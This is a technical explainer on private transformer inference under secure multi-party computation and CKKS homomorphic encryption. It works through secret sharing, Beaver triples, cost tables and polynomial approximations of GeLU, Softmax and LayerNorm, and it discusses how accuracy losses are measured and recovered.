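# Polynomial approximation of GeLU, Softmax and LayerNorm in private transformer inference, and how the lost accuracy is recovered

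## Why encrypted computation struggles with GeLU, Softmax and LayerNorm

Private inference runs a machine-learning model on a server without revealing the user's input to the server. Many designs also hide the model's weights (its trained parameters) from the user. The cryptography involved handles additions and multiplications reasonably efficiently. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, consists largely of these operations, but its layers also contain three functions, GeLU, Softmax and LayerNorm, that require exponentials, divisions, square roots and comparisons. Engineers therefore replace these functions with polynomials or other substitutes that are easier to compute under encryption. This can make the model less accurate, and much of the research is about recovering the lost accuracy.

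A hospital might want to sort its discharge notes by whether they describe a bad reaction to a drug. A company hosts a model that can do this, a version of BERT (a transformer Google released in 2018) that the company has trained further on labelled medical notes. The hospital is not allowed to send patients' notes in readable form, and the company will not share the model's weights because they are its product. Under the requirement stated in *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the company must learn nothing about the notes, and the hospital must learn nothing about the weights beyond what the final answer reveals.

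The guarantee has limits. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) excludes attacks that use the model's answers, such as reconstructing private data from many outputs. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) treats the model's architecture as public and lets the server see the input's length. Most designs also assume "semi-honest" parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn more from the messages than they should. This assumption excludes a company that deliberately returns a wrong answer.

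Private inference relies mainly on two kinds of cryptography. Secure multi-party computation requires the hospital and the company to exchange messages throughout the calculation. Homomorphic encryption needs only one message each way, but the server must do far more computation.

### Secret sharing

In secure multi-party computation (MPC), the parties split every number into random shares and compute on the shares. *MPCFormer* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2022) describes the two-party version. Real systems multiply each decimal number by a large constant and round the result to a 64-bit integer. Two-digit numbers, with sums that wrap round at 100, are enough to show the method.

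Suppose one number in the encoded note is 7. The hospital picks a random number, 62, keeps it, and sends the company 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which wraps round to 7. The company learns nothing from the 45, since every value from 0 to 99 was equally likely. The company likewise splits one of its weights, 5, into 81 for the hospital and 24 for itself.

The hospital and the company can add the two numbers without communicating. The hospital adds its shares (62 + 81 = 143, which wraps round to 43), and the company adds its own (45 + 24 = 69). These new shares add up to 112, which wraps round to 12.

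Multiplication is harder, because the product of the two sums contains terms such as 62 × 24, and no single party holds both factors. The usual remedy is a Beaver triple, named after Donald Beaver, who published the idea in 1991. A triple is two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. If a = 34 and b = 58, for example, the product 1,972 wraps round to c = 72. The parties hold all three numbers in shares before the calculation starts. In CrypTen, an MPC library built at Facebook (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021), a trusted third party supplies the triples.

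| Quantity | Hospital's share | Company's share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (from the note) | 62 | 45 | 7 |
| y (a weight) | 81 | 24 | 5 |
| a | 11 | 23 | 34 |
| b | 90 | 68 | 58 |
| c = ab | 5 | 67 | 72 |
| x − a | 51 | 22 | 73 |
| y − b | 91 | 56 | 47 |
| xy | 23 | 12 | 35 |

The parties reveal only x − a and y − b to each other. Both differences look random because a and b are random and are used only once. Since x = a + 73 and y = b + 47, the product is xy = c + 73b + 47a + 73 × 47. Each party computes the first three terms from its own shares, and the hospital adds the last term. The resulting shares, 23 and 12, add up to 35, the correct product.

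The two parties exchange the differences in one round of communication, in which each sends a message and waits for the other's. Independent multiplications can share a round, so a whole matrix product also takes only one, but a multiplication that depends on the result of another needs a later round.

A comparison takes more rounds because the shares hide the sign of a number. If the hospital holds 62 and the company 45, the secret is 7. If the company holds 35 instead, the secret is 97, which stands for −3 when negative numbers are allowed. The hospital sees 62 in both cases. To find the sign, the parties have to turn their shares into shares of individual bits and add them with a circuit that passes carries along. For 64-bit numbers, Li and colleagues count six rounds for that circuit and one more to turn the resulting sign bit back into ordinary shares. By their count, a comparison therefore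 takes 7 rounds, a multiplication 1 and an addition 0.

The more complicated operations are all built from these. *SecFormer* (2024), a paper on a later MPC system for transformers, lists the following resource requirements per operation, where t is the number of refinement steps.

| Operation | Rounds | Bits exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplication | 1 | 256 |
| Comparison with a constant | 7 | 3,456 |
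| Exponential | 8 | 1,024 |
| Inverse square root | 9 + 3t | 6,400 |
| Reciprocal | 16 + 2t | 10,368 |

CrypTen's methods explain some of these numbers. It computes eˣ by squaring (1 + x/2ⁿ) n times, and eight squarings take eight rounds. It computes 1/x with Newton's method, starting from a guess y and repeating y ← y(2 − xy). With x = 4 and a first guess of 0.2, the next two values are 0.24 and 0.2496, close to the correct answer of 0.25. But the method converges only if the first guess lies between 0 and 2/x, and x is secret. Knott and colleagues therefore compute the guess from x itself, as 3e^(0.5 − x) + 0.003, so the division first requires an exponential.

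### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption (HE) does not need this exchange. The hospital encrypts the note with its own key and sends it to the company. The company uses its own unencrypted weights to add and multiply the encrypted numbers without decrypting them, then returns an answer that only the hospital can decrypt.

Private inference mostly uses CKKS, an encryption scheme named after its four inventors' initials. Cheon, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*. Secure encryption of this kind has to add a little random noise to each message. Earlier schemes kept the noise separate from the message, while CKKS puts it in the message's last digits and treats it as one more rounding error. This suits neural networks, which already work with rounded numbers.

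CKKS stores each number multiplied by a large scale factor. The product of two such numbers contains the factor twice, so the server divides it out once, a step called rescaling. Each rescaling shrinks the ciphertext's modulus, the large integer that limits how large the encrypted numbers can be. A fresh ciphertext therefore has a fixed number of levels, and each multiplication in a chain uses one, while additions use none.

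The multiplicative depth of a calculation is the length of its longest chain of successive multiplications. Computing x⁸ has depth 7 when done by multiplying by x seven times, but only depth 3 when done by squaring three times. A polynomial of degree d needs a depth of at least log₂ d, so using a higher degree for accuracy tends to increase the depth.

When the levels run out, the server has to restore them by bootstrapping, which produces a new ciphertext holding the same numbers. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), who ran the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama-2-7B under CKKS in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, call bootstrapping the scheme's most computationally demanding component. Bootstrapping itself typically uses 10 to 15 levels, according to R-universe's software guide *CKKS Bootstrapping*. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) lists added approximation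 error and delay among its drawbacks. Starting with more levels delays bootstrapping but requires a larger modulus, which slows down every operation and requires larger ciphertexts for the same security.

One HE ciphertext usually holds 2¹⁵ = 32,768 numbers in separate slots, and one operation acts on all of them at once. The depth of a function therefore often matters more than how many times the model evaluates it.

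CKKS offers addition, multiplication and a rotation that moves numbers between slots. It has no comparison or division. Jayashankar and colleagues point out that the server has to approximate every nonlinear function with a polynomial whose degree suits the accuracy the model needs. Engineers fit the polynomial on a chosen range of inputs, called the approximation interval. Outside that interval the error is uncontrolled and can quickly become large, because polynomials grow fast. A wider interval needs a higher degree, which is why Park and colleagues worry about outliers, the few values inside a large language model that far exceed the rest.

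The company can avoid the approximation by sending the encrypted values back to the user at each GeLU, Softmax or LayerNorm. The user decrypts them, applies the function exactly, and encrypts the result again, which restores all its levels. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes two drawbacks: the user has to stay online, and sees values from inside the company's model.

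### The three functions

BERT-base represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of 768 numbers and passes the text through 12 layers. Each layer first applies attention, which combines information across tokens. The model computes a score for every pair of tokens, and Softmax turns each token's row of scores into weights that add up to 1. The layer adds the result of attention to its input and applies LayerNorm. A feed-forward block then expands each token's list to 3,072 numbers with a matrix product, applies GeLU to each number, and shrinks the list back to 768. The layer adds this result to the block's input and applies a second LayerNorm. Other transformers vary this design. Llama, for example, uses a function called SiLU instead of GeLU.

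**GeLU** (Gaussian error linear unit) acts on one number at a time:

GeLU(x) = (x/2) · (1 + erf(x/√2))

Large positive inputs come out almost unchanged and large negative ones come out close to zero, with a smooth bend between. GeLU(3) is 2.996 and GeLU(−3) is −0.004. The awkward part is erf, the Gaussian error function, which is defined by an integral:

erf(u) = (2/√π) ∫₀ᵘ e^(−t²) dt

GeLU uses the error function, erf, which cannot be computed exactly with a finite number of additions and multiplications. CrypTen approximates it with the first terms of a power series, u − u³/3 + u⁵/10 − …, multiplied by 2/√π. Knott and colleagues warn that the series converges poorly for inputs above 1. At u = 3, the first nine terms give about 104, while the true value is 0.99998.

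**Softmax** acts on a row of n scores:

Softmax(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ − τ) / Σₕ e^(xₕ − τ), where τ is the largest score in the row

Softmax turns the scores 2, 1 and 0 into the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Its exponential, maximum and division are all awkward to compute under encryption. Subtracting the maximum, τ, from every score keeps the exponentials between 0 and 1. Without this step, a score of 20 would produce e²⁰, which is nearly half a billion and would overflow a system with limited room for each number. The subtraction doesn't change the result in exact arithmetic, because e^(−τ) cancels between the numerator and denominator.

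This safety measure is slow under MPC. CrypTen finds the maximum by a knockout tournament, so a row of 512 scores needs nine successive comparisons, which take 63 communication rounds, not counting the multiplications that carry the winners forward. Over 12 layers, that makes 756 rounds. The waiting takes about a quarter of a second on a local network with a 0.3-millisecond round trip, which Zeng and colleagues give as a common test setting, and about a minute in their long-distance setting, where the round trip is 80 milliseconds.

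**LayerNorm** acts on the n = 768 numbers of one token:

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βᵢ

Here μ is the mean of the n numbers and σ² is their variance, (1/n) Σₕ (xₕ − μ)². The model learns γ and β in training, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mean and variance need only additions, multiplications and a division by the known number n, but the inverse square root is harder to compute. It is 10 when the variance is 0.01, 1 when the variance is 1, and 0.1 when the variance is 100. A polynomial has difficulty following a curve that is steep near zero and flat further out. Newton's method works here too, with y ← ½y(3 − vy²) for a variance v, but each step as written needs three multiplications in a row, and the method again needs a decent first guess.

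### Where the time goes

Li and colleagues measured how long all this takes for the unaltered BERT-base on an input of 512 tokens. They ran CrypTen on two rented Amazon machines, one for the user and one for the model's owner, each with a V100 graphics card, over a 10-gigabit connection. One inference took 59.0 seconds, compared with less than one second without encryption.

| Operation | Data exchanged | Communication | Computation | Total |
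|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 50.3 GB | 34.1 s | 5.9 s | 40.0 s |
| GeLU | 14.8 GB | 9.6 s | 1.4 s | 11.0 s |
| Matrix products | 3.5 GB | 2.5 s | 5.0 s | 7.5 s |
| Everything else | not listed | 0.3 s | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| All | | 46.5 s | 12.5 s | 59.0 s |

Softmax and GeLU together account for 86 per cent of the time, while the matrix products, which make up most of the work in ordinary inference, account for 13 per cent. Communication takes up nearly four-fifths of the total time. The Softmax traffic moved at about 1.5 gigabytes a second, which is roughly the capacity of such a connection, so the volume of data limited the speed in this test more than the number of rounds did. Over a slow long-distance link, both would slow the computation.

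The table has no separate row for LayerNorm, whose time is presumably included in the last half-second. It would take so little time because the model computes few inverse square roots. With 12 attention heads (parallel copies of attention) in each of 12 layers, a 512-token input requires about 38 million exponentials and 19 million evaluations of GeLU, but only some 12,000 inverse square roots, one per token for each LayerNorm. The small number helps much less under HE, because a long chain of multiplications uses up the same number of levels whether it is applied to one slot or 32,768.

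This measurement comes from one system in 2022, so its exact timings are a poor guide to other systems. *SecFormer* reports 71 seconds for the same model and input length on an MPC library, with a similar ranking of costs and 77 per cent of the time spent in Softmax and GeLU. Jayashankar and colleagues have since run BERT-base under CKKS in 8.8 seconds on several graphics cards, but they used different cryptography and far stronger hardware, so the times are not comparable. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, thought the published figures uneven enough to re-run representative systems under standard conditions. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in another review titled *SoK*, put the remaining gap between inference under CKKS and ordinary inference at about four orders of magnitude.

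### Three ways to respond

An engineer can replace each function with a close approximation and keep the original weights without retraining. The approximation stays within a small error of the true function on its interval, so the rest of the network receives nearly the same numbers as before. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach under CKKS, as do NEXUS and THOR, two earlier systems in its comparisons.

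Another approach is to replace the original function with a crude approximation that takes little computation, then retrain the model. The approximation's values may be far from the original's. MPCFormer, for example, replaces GeLU with a quadratic called Quad (0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5), which gives 10.5 at x = −10, where GeLU is practically zero. The original weights do not suit such a function, so retraining has to adapt them to it.

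The altered model is retrained by fine-tuning, knowledge distillation, or both. Fine-tuning continues its training on labelled examples of a task, such as notes that staff have marked as describing a drug reaction or not. Knowledge distillation trains the altered model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the original model (the teacher) on the same texts, and often the values inside the teacher's layers as well. The student then has thousands of numbers to match for each text instead of a single label.

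The third response is to train an architecture built for encryption. Before training begins, the designers choose functions that are efficient under encryption, so the weights are trained with those functions and there is no original model to imitate.

A system can make different choices for different functions. *SecFormer*, for example, computes GeLU accurately but replaces Softmax with a crude substitute. Al Badawi and colleagues found that only 20 per cent of the CKKS implementations they surveyed run a standard model without retraining or substitutions while keeping the whole prompt encrypted.

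### Measuring what the model has lost

Nearly everyone tests BERT-type models on GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English tasks that Alex Wang and colleagues published in 2018. The eight tasks used in private inference work differ greatly in size. The last column gives the scores that Li and colleagues obtained for BERT-base with its original functions.

| Task | What the model decides | Training examples | Measure | BERT-base |
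|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or neither | 393,000 | Accuracy | 84.7 / 85.0 |
| QQP | Whether two questions ask the same thing | 364,000 | F1 | 88.1 |
| QNLI | Whether a passage answers a question | 108,000 | Accuracy | 91.7 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is favourable | 67,000 | Accuracy | 93.1 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is acceptable English | 8,500 | Matthews correlation | 57.8 |
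| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 5,700 | Correlation with human ratings | 89.1 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 3,500 | F1 | 90.3 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence implies another | 2,500 | Accuracy | 69.7 |

MNLI has two scores because it has two test sets, one with the kinds of text found in training and one with other kinds. The small tasks matter for retraining because a model with damaged functions has only a few thousand examples there to recover from.

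The measures treat a broken model very differently. Suppose 70 of 100 sentences are acceptable English, and a model has collapsed so far that it answers "acceptable" every time. Its accuracy is 70 per cent. F1, which combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of true positives found, comes out at 82 per cent. The Matthews correlation is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

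where TP and TN count the correct positive and negative answers, and FP and FN the wrong ones. A model that never answers "unacceptable" has no negative answers of either sort, so TN and FN are both 0 and the numerator vanishes. The denominator vanishes too, and by convention the score is then 0. A CoLA score of 0 therefore points to a model whose answers carry no information about the sentences, while an F1 of 80 on MRPC may mean much the same and look respectable. Averages hide this further. A complete collapse on CoLA, from 57.8 to 0, takes only about seven points off the mean of eight tasks.

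GLUE tasks require one decision per text, whereas a language model that writes text has to predict the next token repeatedly. The usual measure for this is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss over the tokens in a test text. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, the same as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a rise of 0.1 in the average loss raises it by about 10.5 per cent. A small error in a classifier's internal numbers does not change its decision as long as the right label still ranks first, but any shift in the probability of the right token affects perplexity, even if the model's first choice stays the same.

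## Measuring input ranges and fitting a polynomial to GeLU

GeLU is the simplest of the three functions to replace, because it acts on one number at a time and its graph has a single gentle bend. To fit a polynomial to it, an engineer runs the original model on sample texts, records the inputs to each GeLU, and picks an interval that covers them. The engineer then chooses an error measure, raises the polynomial's degree until the error is small enough, and checks that the encryption scheme supports the resulting depth. If it doesn't, the engineer has to narrow the interval or accept more error.

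### Recording the inputs

The sample texts, called calibration data, do not need to be encrypted, because the company can run its own model on public text. They should resemble what users will send and be separate from the texts later used to test the model's accuracy.

*SPA* (Li, Wu and Miao, 2026), a method for approximating GeLU and similar activation functions under CKKS, recorded the input range of each channel separately. A channel is one of the numbers that a feed-forward block computes for every token just before the activation function. Google's Gemma-4-E2B has 337,920 channels across 35 layers. After calibration on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, *SPA* assigned the interval [−5, 5] to 292,421 channels, [−20, 20] to 45,496, and [−32, 32] to the remaining three.

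Those three channels would set the interval for the entire model if every GeLU shared one polynomial. The range also depends on the text. In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, three channels again went beyond 20, but the interval that covered them was [−40, 40] for HellaSwag, [−56, 56] for school reading-comprehension questions and [−80, 80] for Wikipedia articles. Calibration therefore estimates the range but doesn't guarantee it, because a user's text can produce a larger value than any sample did.

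### The half that needs no fitting

GeLU has a symmetry that simplifies every fit. It can be written as GeLU(x) = x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) = ½(1 + erf(x/√2)) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The normal curve is symmetric about zero, so Φ(−x) = 1 − Φ(x). Therefore

GeLU(−x) = −x · (1 − Φ(x)) = GeLU(x) − x

and so GeLU(x) − GeLU(−x) = x. At x = 2, for instance, 1.9545 − (−0.0455) = 2.

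Any function splits into an odd part, (f(x) − f(−x))/2, and an even part, (f(x) + f(−x))/2. GeLU's odd part is exactly x/2, so only the even part needs an approximation. That even part, GeLU(x) − x/2, has the same value at x and −x, which means that it depends only on x². The polynomial can therefore take the form

x/2 + q(x²)

where q is a polynomial with half as many coefficients to find.

Li and colleagues prove that restricting the search to this form does not increase the smallest achievable maximum error on a symmetric interval. If a polynomial p has error e(x) = GeLU(x) − p(x), replacing its odd part with x/2 and keeping its even part changes the error to (e(x) + e(−x))/2. Because this is an average of two values of e, its largest absolute value on the interval cannot exceed that of e. The degree stays the same unless the highest power in p is odd, in which case that term drops out.

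SiLU, the activation function in Llama, has the same property. It equals x · σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and the property holds because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x). For example, SiLU(2) is 1.762 and SiLU(−2) is −0.238, which again differ by 2.

### Choosing an error measure

The best polynomial depends on how closeness to GeLU is measured. A Taylor series matches GeLU and its derivatives at one point, here zero. Over the interval, least squares minimises the average squared error, and a minimax fit minimises the largest error. Weighted least squares counts errors more heavily where inputs are common.

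The differences are easiest to see with quadratics, which are too crude for an accurate fit but can be calculated by hand. The weighted fit in the table assumes that inputs follow a standard normal distribution. Each error is the polynomial's value minus GeLU's, and the errors are equal at x and −x because all four polynomials have x/2 as their linear term.

| Error measure | Best quadratic | Error at 0 | At ±1 | At ±2 | At ±4 |
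|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor series at 0 | 0.399x² + 0.5x | 0 | 0.058 | 0.641 | 4.383 |
| Least squares on [−4, 4] | 0.128x² + 0.5x + 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.043 | −0.187 | 0.300 |
| Minimax on [−4, 4] | 0.125x² + 0.5x + 0.232 | 0.232 | 0.016 | −0.222 | 0.232 |
| Weighted least squares | 0.212x² + 0.5x + 0.071 | 0.071 | −0.059 | −0.038 | 1.456 |

The Taylor polynomial is excellent near zero and useless at 4, and more terms help only slowly, as with CrypTen's series for erf.

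The minimax fit's error alternates in sign across the interval, reaching the same size, 0.232, at each peak. The Remez algorithm uses this pattern to find the fit. It starts from a set of trial points, solves for the polynomial whose error has equal size and alternating sign at those points, moves the points to where the error peaks, and repeats until the peaks stop moving. A minimax fit is useful for bounding the worst-case error, but it gives rare inputs near the ends of the interval as much weight as common ones in the middle.

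The weighted fit gives up accuracy on rare inputs to gain accuracy on common ones. Its error stays near or below 0.1 for inputs between −2 and 2, which cover 95 per cent of a standard normal distribution, but at 4 it is six times that of the minimax fit. *Nimbus* (2024), a two-party inference system, applies this idea to real models, fitting low-degree polynomials according to the distribution of each function's inputs. It reports an average accuracy loss of 0.08 per cent. The small loss can be credited to the fit alone only if the model's weights stay fixed, because fine-tuning can also compensate for an approximation's errors. Weighting also risks larger errors if users' texts produce a different input distribution from the calibration data, because more inputs can then fall where the fit is worst.

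### Interval, degree and depth

Widening the interval makes GeLU harder to fit. Its bend is a few units wide, and rescaling [−R, R] to [−1, 1] divides that width by R. For large R, the bend looks like the sharp corner of ReLU, the function that equals x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Polynomials are smooth everywhere, so they approximate corners poorly. The best quadratic for ReLU on [−R, R] has a maximum error of R/16, which is 0.25 on [−4, 4] and 1.25 on [−20, 20].

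A higher degree brings the error down again, and for SiLU the rate has a formula. In Li and colleagues' analysis, each additional power of x² multiplies the smallest achievable error by approximately

ρ = (√(R² + π²) − π) / (√(R² + π²) + π)

This is 0.31 for R = 5 and 0.73 for R = 20, so making the error ten times smaller takes about 4 more degrees on [−5, 5] and about 15 more on [−20, 20]. On [−5, 5], raising the degree of the fitted polynomial from 6 to 14 reduced SiLU's maximum error from 0.0205 to 0.00018, a factor of 115, as the formula predicts. For GeLU, the error eventually falls faster than any fixed rate because erf has no singularities, but wider intervals still need higher degrees. Degree 22 gave a maximum error of 0.0000066 on [−5, 5], while degree 62 gave 0.00043 on [−20, 20].

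Choosing too narrow an interval is worse than choosing too low a degree. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *PUMA*, a three-party MPC system, fit the middle of GeLU with

0.00181x⁶ − 0.03769x⁴ + 0.36033x² + 0.5x + 0.00853

for inputs from −1.95 to 3. (The 0.5x is the odd part from the symmetry above.) The polynomial gives 3.02 at x = 3, which is nearly right. It gives 5.5 at x = 4, 16.2 at x = 5 and 1,471 at x = 10. Beyond the interval nothing holds the large terms in balance, and x⁶ soon outgrows all the others. PUMA never uses the polynomial out there, but a system without comparisons would have no way to avoid it. The next matrix product would then mix the 1,471 into all 768 numbers for that token.

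The remaining check is the depth. A polynomial of degree 62 needs at least six successive multiplications, against five for degree 22, so the depth rises slowly. The number of multiplications rises faster, and the order of the calculation affects both. SPA's fit of degree 14 in x is a polynomial of degree 7 in a variable t, which is x² rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Computing t², t³ and so on up to t⁷ would take six multiplications on top of the one for x². SPA instead splits the polynomial into two cubics:

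q = B₀(t) + T₄(t) · B₁(t)

Here T₄ is a Chebyshev polynomial, one of a family whose values stay between −1 and 1 on the interval. The server needs five multiplications: one for x², three for T₂, T₃ and T₄, and one to join the halves. The calculation uses six levels, including those for multiplying by public constants.

Fitting a polynomial more accurately than the arithmetic can represent gains nothing. In *BOLT*, which combines MPC with homomorphic encryption, Pang, Zhu and colleagues keep 11 binary digits after the point when computing GeLU, so neighbouring values are about 0.0005 apart. CKKS usually has finer steps, but its precision is also limited. In SPA's tests on [−20, 20], polynomials designed for a maximum error of 0.001 met that target with CKKS scales of 46 and 42 bits, but not with a scale of 38 bits. They also missed the target when Li and colleagues rounded the coefficients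 to three decimal places.

### Quad

MPCFormer's Quad, 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5, ignores most of this procedure. Putting a few inputs through both functions gives the following.

| x | GeLU(x) | Quad(x) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.000 | 10.5 | 10.500 |
| −4 | 0.000 | 1.5 | 1.500 |
| −2 | −0.046 | 0.5 | 0.546 |
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.875 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 1.954 | 1.5 | −0.454 |
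| 4 | 4.000 | 3.5 | −0.500 |
| 10 | 10.000 | 15.5 | 5.500 |

Quad is close to GeLU only near x = 1 and near a second crossing further right. Its minimum is 0.375, at x = −1, so it never brings a channel's output close to zero the way GeLU does for negative inputs.

Replacing an activation function with a single quadratic predates private transformer inference. *Faster CryptoNets* (2018), by Chou, Beal and colleagues, replaced ReLU this way for encrypted image classification. The minimax quadratic for ReLU on [−4, 4] is 0.125x² + 0.5x + 0.25. Quad has the same coefficients with the last two swapped. The swap may have been deliberate or a mistake, but it makes the fit to GeLU worse. The ReLU quadratic has the correct linear term, x/2, and stays within about 0.25 of GeLU throughout [−4, 4], while Quad is off by 1.5 at x = −4.

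Quad is appealing because it needs only a single squaring, which *SecFormer* lists as taking one round and 128 bits of communication, a small fraction of what a comparison takes. *MPCFormer* relied on retraining to make up for Quad's poor fit.

### Piecewise fits and their comparisons

MPC systems can compare numbers, at a price, and this allows a much better fit at low degree. GeLU is almost 0 on the far left and almost x on the far right, so a polynomial has to cover only the bend. PUMA uses four pieces:

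- 0 for x below −4
- a cubic from −4 to −1.95
- the degree-6 polynomial above from −1.95 to 3
- x itself above 3

The parties do not know x, so they cannot pick the right piece and instead compute both polynomials for every input. They also compare x with −4, −1.95 and 3, which gives three secret bits. They combine these bits into one selector for each nonzero piece, which is 1 if x lies in that piece's range and 0 otherwise. They then multiply each piece by its selector and add the products, so the wrong pieces contribute 0.

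Dong and colleagues fitted both polynomials with an ordinary least-squares routine from the Python library NumPy, and report a mean error below 0.0017 and a maximum below 0.0141. The reported maximum looks slightly too low, because the coefficients they print give an error of 0.020 at x = 3, the right-hand end of the degree-6 piece.

The comparisons require far more communication than the polynomials. PUMA computes all the powers it needs with three squarings and one multiplication. Under *SecFormer*'s two-party protocols, those operations would take 640 bits of communication, and the three comparisons would take 10,368. The figures are different for PUMA's three-party protocol, but the gap explains why later designers concentrated on removing comparisons or making them more efficient.

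BOLT has a single polynomial and narrower limits. For inputs between −2.7 and 2.7 it computes

0.0208|x|⁴ − 0.1835|x|³ + 0.5411|x|² − 0.0380|x| + 0.0016 + 0.5x

and outside them it uses 0 or x. Pang and colleagues also start from the symmetry, which is why everything but the last term depends on |x|. Using |x| instead of x² lets them include odd powers, so the fit needs only to follow GeLU's even part on the positive side, and the Remez algorithm can do that well with degree 4. At x = 2 the result is 1.9553, against a true value of 1.9545.

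Computing |x| takes one comparison, to find the sign of x. A second comparison, of |x| with 2.7, detects both tails, where (|x| + x)/2 gives the right answer, 0 on the left and x on the right. BOLT also evaluates its degree-4 polynomial with two multiplications of secret numbers instead of the usual three. Because the coefficients are public, the designers can rearrange the polynomial in advance with a method that Theodore Motzkin published in 1955. The parties then compute one quadratic in |x| and multiply it by a slightly altered copy of itself.

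The average error is about 0.001 on [−5, 5]. The largest error lies just outside the polynomial's range. At 2.7, the line y = x is 0.009 above GeLU, several times the polynomial's error at that point. Widening the range would reduce this error, but the polynomial would then have to fit more of the curve. BOLT's published accuracy includes a round of fine-tuning with the approximations in place, so it does not measure the fit alone.

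*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for fine-tuning models under MPC, uses wider limits and comparisons that need less communication. It approximates GeLU with x/2 plus a degree-7 polynomial in x²/16 between −4 and 4, and with ReLU outside that range. At ±4 ReLU and GeLU differ by only 0.0001, so a wrong comparison result near the boundary barely changes the output, and the comparisons can use shortened copies of the numbers. A 32-bit comparison needs less than half the communication of a 64-bit one, and a 16-bit comparison needs about a fifth. GeLU still accounted for the largest share of communication, 15.3 of the 25.9 gigabytes that each party exchanged in one training step on SST-2, the film-review task.

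### Sine waves and lookup tables

Polynomials are the natural choice when addition and multiplication are the only cheap operations, but MPC offers others. *SecFormer* approximates erf with sine waves. For u = x/√2 it uses −1 below −1.7, 1 above 1.7, and between them

erf(u) ≈ 1.258 sin(πu/10) − 0.030 sin(2πu/10) + 0.382 sin(3πu/10) − 0.052 sin(4πu/10) + 0.196 sin(5πu/10) − 0.062 sin(6πu/10) + 0.118 sin(7πu/10)

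This is a Fourier series with a period of 20, cut off after seven terms. At u = 1 it gives 0.863, while erf is 0.843, which causes an error of about 0.014 in GeLU. The approximation is less accurate than BOLT's fit but much more accurate than Quad.

Sines are cheap because of the angle-addition formula. Suppose a helper has given the parties shares of sin t and cos t for a random t. The parties reveal u − t, which looks random, and each can then compute its share of

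sin u = sin(u − t) cos t + cos(u − t) sin t

without further messages, since sin(u − t) and cos(u − t) are now public numbers. *SecFormer* lists one round and 42 bits for a sine, so seven of them cost 294 bits. The two comparisons that locate u cost 6,912 bits at the same prices, and they dominate the total just as they do in PUMA.

Hao, Li and colleagues, in *Iron*, an earlier two-party system, instead aim for numerical precision with lookup tables. As Pang and colleagues describe it, Iron starts from a well-known formula for GeLU that uses the hyperbolic tangent:

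GeLU(x) ≈ (x/2) · (1 + tanh(√(2/π) · (x + 0.044715x³)))

At x = 3, the tanh formula for GeLU differs from the exact erf version by 0.0004. Some models, including Gemma, were trained with the tanh formula, so for them the erf version is the approximation. Iron computes tanh from an exponential and a reciprocal, both of which use lookup tables.

Oblivious transfer lets one party read an entry from another party's table without revealing which one. Hao and colleagues give the communication required as 2λ + kℓ bits for a table of k entries of ℓ bits each, where λ is the security level, typically 128. Looking up a 16-bit answer takes 4,352 bits if the table covers every 8-bit input, and over a million if it covers every 16-bit input. Long inputs therefore have to be cut into pieces. This works for exponentials because e^(a + b) = e^a · e^b, but it takes several lookups and a multiplication to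 combine the pieces. Pang and colleagues attribute more than half of Iron's running time to GeLU.

### Fits for CKKS

Piecewise designs are much less attractive under CKKS, because the server has no efficient way to compare values, evaluate a sine or look up a table. It can approximate a comparison with a polynomial that is close to 0 on one side of a threshold and close to 1 on the other, but the steep jump between them requires a high degree. NEXUS selects between pieces this way under CKKS, so its calculation needs many multiplications in sequence.

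MOAI avoids selection by fitting a single polynomial f to erf(x/√2) and then computing x(1 + f(x))/2. If f has only odd powers, this also keeps the x/2 term exact. The last step multiplies any error in f by x/2, which is a drawback on wide intervals. At x = 20, an error of 0.0001 in f becomes an error of 0.001 in GeLU. SPA fits the even part of GeLU directly, so its error is not multiplied by x/2.

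Li and colleagues timed the three methods on an Intel server processor, computing GeLU for 32,768 encrypted numbers at once. They tested several versions of SPA with different degrees; the table lists the "balanced" one. The table counts only multiplications between two ciphertexts.

| Interval | Method | Multiplications | Levels | Time | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−5, 5] | SPA | 7 | 6 | 1.59 s | 0.0000072 |
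| [−5, 5] | MOAI | 23 | 8 | 5.16 s | 0.0000038 |
| [−5, 5] | NEXUS | 48 | 18 | 6.98 s | 0.00069 |
| [−20, 20] | SPA | 12 | 8 | 4.74 s | 0.00044 |
| [−20, 20] | MOAI | 29 | 14 | 8.55 s | 0.0045 |
| [−20, 20] | NEXUS | 68 | 26 | 15.21 s | 6.49 |

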